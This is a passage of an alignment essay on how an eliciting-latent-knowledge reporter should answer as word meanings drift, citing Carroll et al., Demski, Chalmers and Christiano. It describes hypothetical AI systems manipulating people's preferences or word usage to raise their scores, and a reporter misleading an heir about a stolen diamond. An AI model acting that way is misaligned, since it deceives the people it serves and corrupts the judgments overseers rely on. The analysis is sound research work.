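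Freezing the language in 2026 works for both questions only because one shift came before that date and the other came after it. Suppose that between 2040 and 2060 a mapping error moves the name of a sandbank to a nearby island, where people then build a town. Over the same 20 years, "diamond" comes to mean anything that looks like a diamond. In 2080 one person asks the way to the town and the heir asks about her diamond. Because both words shifted over the same years, a rule based only on dates gives either the old meaning for both or the new meaning for both. The old meanings would send the visitor to a sandbank, and the new ones would hide the theft from the heir. Using the language of 50 years earlier would not help, because that also gives the old meaning for both.

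Research on changing preferences has run into the same difficulty. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences an AI system can influence, and ask which version of that person should judge what the system does. In one example, the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. If Bob judges each step by his preferences at the time, the system loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one. After three exposures it is 100 points ahead, so its highest-scoring plan is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

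Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if he isn't initially interested in conspiracy theories. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. So we can't always use the mathematics to decide which Bob should judge, just as we can't use dates to decide which meaning to use. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing and found flaws in all of them. Some encouraged unwanted influence, and others were so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing.

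A reporter has an easier task than Bob's system because it can answer a question in two meanings at once, while Bob's system must either show him the material or not.

A fixed date does make sense when people have already made a commitment in particular words. Chalmers notes in *Verbal Disputes* that a word's meaning can have serious practical consequences when a law, contract or promise depends on it. Suppose the heir's great-grandmother insured "the diamond" in 2026. The insurer presumably agreed to cover a stone, and a reporter that certified in 2080 that the diamond was still there would give the company an excuse not to pay. But the date here comes from the contract, which gives developers no reason to choose one date for every question.

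### When a shift is harmless

If dates don't separate the two cases, something else about the shifts must. Three possible marks of a harmless shift are:

- speakers would endorse the new use if they knew the facts;
- they keep a way to talk about the old referent;
- the reporter's own system did not cause the shift in order to make its answers true.

The shift in what "Madagascar" refers to has all three marks. People who learn the name's history are happy to keep using it for the island, they can still talk about Mogadishu, and no AI system was involved in the change. But a shift can have any one of these marks and still do harm.

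Suppose almost everyone in 2080 would endorse the new use of "diamond", because they deal with pictures all day and never with stones. A few toolmakers still need stones for their drills, but they receive pictures when they order diamonds, and everyone else's approval does not help them. That approval might not even be good evidence of what everyone else wants, since subtle manipulation can produce approval too.

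A way to talk about the old referent doesn't protect someone who doesn't think to use it. The heir could ask about "the hard crystal of carbon", but "diamond" is the ordinary word and she has no reason to suspect that its referent has changed.

She would lose just as much if her vault's system had played no part in the shift. Another company's pictures might have caused it, or the habits of millions of people who meant no harm. A system can also cause a harmless shift to make its answers true. Suppose an AI mapping service swaps the names of two neighbouring hills and, instead of correcting the error, repeats it until hikers adopt the wrong names. If the signposts, guidebooks and rescue teams all change at the same time, nobody gets lost. The service still deserves suspicion, because a system that can make its errors true has less reason to avoid them.

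In all the harmful cases, someone would act differently if she knew about the old referent, and the answer doesn't tell her. The toolmakers would cancel their orders and the heir would call the police. A traveller on her way to Madagascar would not change her ticket after learning about the coast near Mogadishu. Whether anyone would act differently is probably a better guide than any of the three marks, though the marks may help developers decide which words to check. But to use this test, a reporter has to predict how people would respond to facts they don't have, as the informed-answer policy also requires.

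### What the asker would accept if she knew the facts

Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* describes a reporter of this general kind. The reporter answers a question by working out the probability that an ideally reasoning human would give each answer after considering the complete record of the predictor's computation. Demski calls the idea "a bit absurd", since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and see what they can find. But he argues that we could never come to trust a reporter that did better, because if people could recognise it as better by thinking for long enough, the ideal human would already have taken its advice.

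As Demski admits, this does little to reassure anyone who doesn't trust human reasoning. It also leaves out the choice of language. An ideal reasoner from 2026 and one from 2080 could draw the same conclusions about the vault from the same record and still give opposite answers to "Is the diamond there?" The informed-answer policy depends on a particular person's reaction, which several things can distort.

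One is how long the asker has to think. Chalmers imagines someone who believes that any false statement is a lie, and so says that Sue lied, although he knows she believed what she said. On reflection he takes it back, because he realises that this isn't what "lie" means. His first reaction was a poor guide to what he means by the word, which is a reason to give the asker time. But the longer she thinks, the more likely she is to change how she uses her own word.

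Another is that an AI system will probably inform her. It could put the theft in its first sentence or on page 40 of a report about the vault's maintenance. Both versions would contain all the facts, but she might react quite differently to them. Simulating her reaction doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose how the simulation presents the facts. She may also have stopped caring about stones because AI pictures surrounded her for 50 years. She could then hear the whole story, clearly told, and still find "yes" adequate.

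Christiano and colleagues face a similar problem with a system that acquires money and influence on people's behalf. They would like to judge its plans by asking how happy future people will be with the results, since those people will be better able to understand what happened. But it might be easier for the system to manipulate them into being happy than to make money in a competitive economy. They propose separating the people who judge a future from the people living in it. People in one possible future would evaluate another by asking the AI system what it predicts will happen there. Making a future's inhabitants easy to satisfy would then not raise that future's score. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018.

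In the vault example, the system might keep the stone safe in one future, and in another lose it and teach everyone to use "diamond" for the picture. People in the second future would report that the diamond was there and that they were satisfied. An outside judge would ask about a stone, because that is what "diamond" refers to in her language, and she would learn that it was lost. The separation was meant to guard against manipulated preferences, but it would also help with manipulated word meanings.

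However, the judge brings her own language and interests. A judge from 13th-century Africa who heard that sailors had landed on Madagascar, a large island, would think the sailors were lost or the AI system was wrong, unless the system translated for her. A judge from 2026 might insist on guarding stones that nobody in 2080 wanted. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the second difficulty, that a judge may have different preferences from anyone in the world she is judging, but think the basic idea can probably work.

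The choice of judge matters even more if ordinary use of AI would cause the shift. People in most possible futures would then use "diamond" for appearances, and a judge from one of those futures would be no more likely than the people she was judging to ask about a stone. The developers would need a judge whose use of the word had not shifted. They could choose one from before the shift, but this would bring back some of the problems of a fixed date.

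### Questions whose meaning depends on the future

So far we have assumed that a question's meaning is settled by the time someone asks it. According to Michaelson's Futurism, this is false for some uses of names. If the view also applies to "diamond", it complicates all four policies.

Suppose that in 2045, midway through the shift, the heir's mother asks whether the diamond is there. Under the present-language policy, the reporter has to answer in the language of 2045, but some of what fixes the reference of its words may not have happened yet. Michaelson leaves open whether the reference of such an utterance is indeterminate until later events settle it or already determinate because of what will happen. If it is indeterminate, a "yes" may be neither true nor false when the reporter gives it. If it is determinate, the answer is already true or false, but nobody in 2045 can be sure which.

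A fixed date avoids this only if it comes before any doubtful uses. Michaelson suggests that if the wind had blown Diogo Dias's crew in another direction, a different island, perhaps Ngazidja, might have become known as Madagascar. If a reporter's language were frozen on the day the crew landed, the meaning of "Madagascar" in it would still depend on how sailors used the name afterwards. If AI pictures have already led some people to take the first steps towards a new use of "diamond", what the word means to a reporter frozen in 2026 could also depend on later use.

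The informed-answer policy has a related problem, because some of the facts the asker would need are about the future. The reporter could either leave them out, so that the asker wouldn't know everything that determines what she meant, or try to predict them. To say what is on a pedestal tonight, it would then have to forecast how people will speak decades from now.

The reporter's own answers could also change what "diamond" means. Suppose it says "The diamond is there" in 2045, when the stone is gone. Auditors in 2046 would count this as an error. But if such answers lead people to use "diamond" for the appearance of a diamond, one of them might have been an unintended baptism, and auditors in 2080 might mark the 2045 answer correct. A reporter that could influence how people speak could therefore improve its record on past answers as well as future ones.

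Michaelson allows that a deliberate baptism, unlike an unintended one, can depend on the intention behind it. The owner could therefore partly solve the problem by naming the stone "Vera" when the jeweller delivers it and asking about Vera from then on. Later speakers might move the name to something else, as they did with "Madagascar", but that would start a new practice and need not change what her own questions were about. The remedy might still fail if she pointed at the screen and said "Vera is there", because she would then be in the same position as Dias pointing at the island.

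Separate reporting is least affected by these difficulties. If a question belongs to two practices, the reporter can answer relative to each without knowing which one people will keep using.

### An answer in two parts

Splitting a question in two is an old way to end an argument. Chalmers takes his main example from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk always stays between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. James replied that they have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

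Chalmers adds a case that counts against simply following present usage. Suppose both sides mean by "go round" whatever their community means by it, and the community has only one meaning. One side is then right and the other wrong, but the dispute is just as pointless because they agree on how the man and the squirrel moved. Similarly, a reporter could correctly apply the current meaning of "diamond" and leave the heir knowing no more about her vault than she could see on the screen.

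If she asks whether the diamond is there, a separate-report answer might be:

> The hard crystal that a jeweller weighed and put on the pedestal on 3 May 2026 is gone. Someone took it out of the building last night. I can't explain in terms you know how they opened the vault. A piece of glass of the same shape is on the pedestal, and the screen shows the glass. The answer is no if you mean the crystal, and yes if you mean what you can see on the screen.

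The answer identifies the stone by its history rather than by a definition of "diamond". Christiano and colleagues do something similar with their strawberry. Repeatedly asking where the strawberry and the plant it grew on came from eventually leads to an ordinary plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. The jeweller's visit plays the same role in the vault example. The answer doesn't explain how the theft was done, which narrow elicitation allows.

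This answer is 80 words long. If the reporter gave one this long in each of the 1,000 runs imagined earlier, it would produce 80,000 words, and people would soon stop reading them. But the stone reading and the feed reading disagree in only 10 of those runs. If the reporter gave the long answer in those 10 and said "yes" or "no" in the other 990, it would need 1,790 words. The problem gets worse as more words shift. Three words with two meanings each give a sentence up to eight readings, so "Is the diamond safe in the vault?" could need a very long answer.

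The reporter also has to know which differences are worth reporting. Most people booking a flight to Madagascar, for example, don't need to hear about the Somali coast. Christiano and colleagues would have the reporter reveal when the history behind a picture differs from the one people naturally assume. In 2026 that rule would make it mention the theft, because viewers assume there is a stone behind the picture. By 2080 viewers might no longer assume this, in which case the rule would not make it mention the theft. To be useful to the heir, the reporter would need a standing instruction to mention physical objects, and someone would have to write it before people stopped thinking about such objects. So separate reporting also depends on a choice someone made at a particular date, though the choice is about what to mention rather than what words mean.

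None of this makes the reporter better informed. A human simulator could base both parts of its answer on the screen, telling the heir that the crystal was on the pedestal and that the picture showed it, so developers would still need a direct translator.

Finally, the answer works only if the heir understands "crystal", "jeweller", "glass" and "pedestal" as we do. If "crystal" had shifted along with "diamond", the answer's first sentence would be false in her language, and the reporter would need another description. Words for things that people still handle every day are less likely to have shifted, so the reporter could tell her that the object on the pedestal will not scratch a window. If too few words had kept their old referents even for that description, the reporter could ask her to come to the vault and try to scratch the glass with the object.
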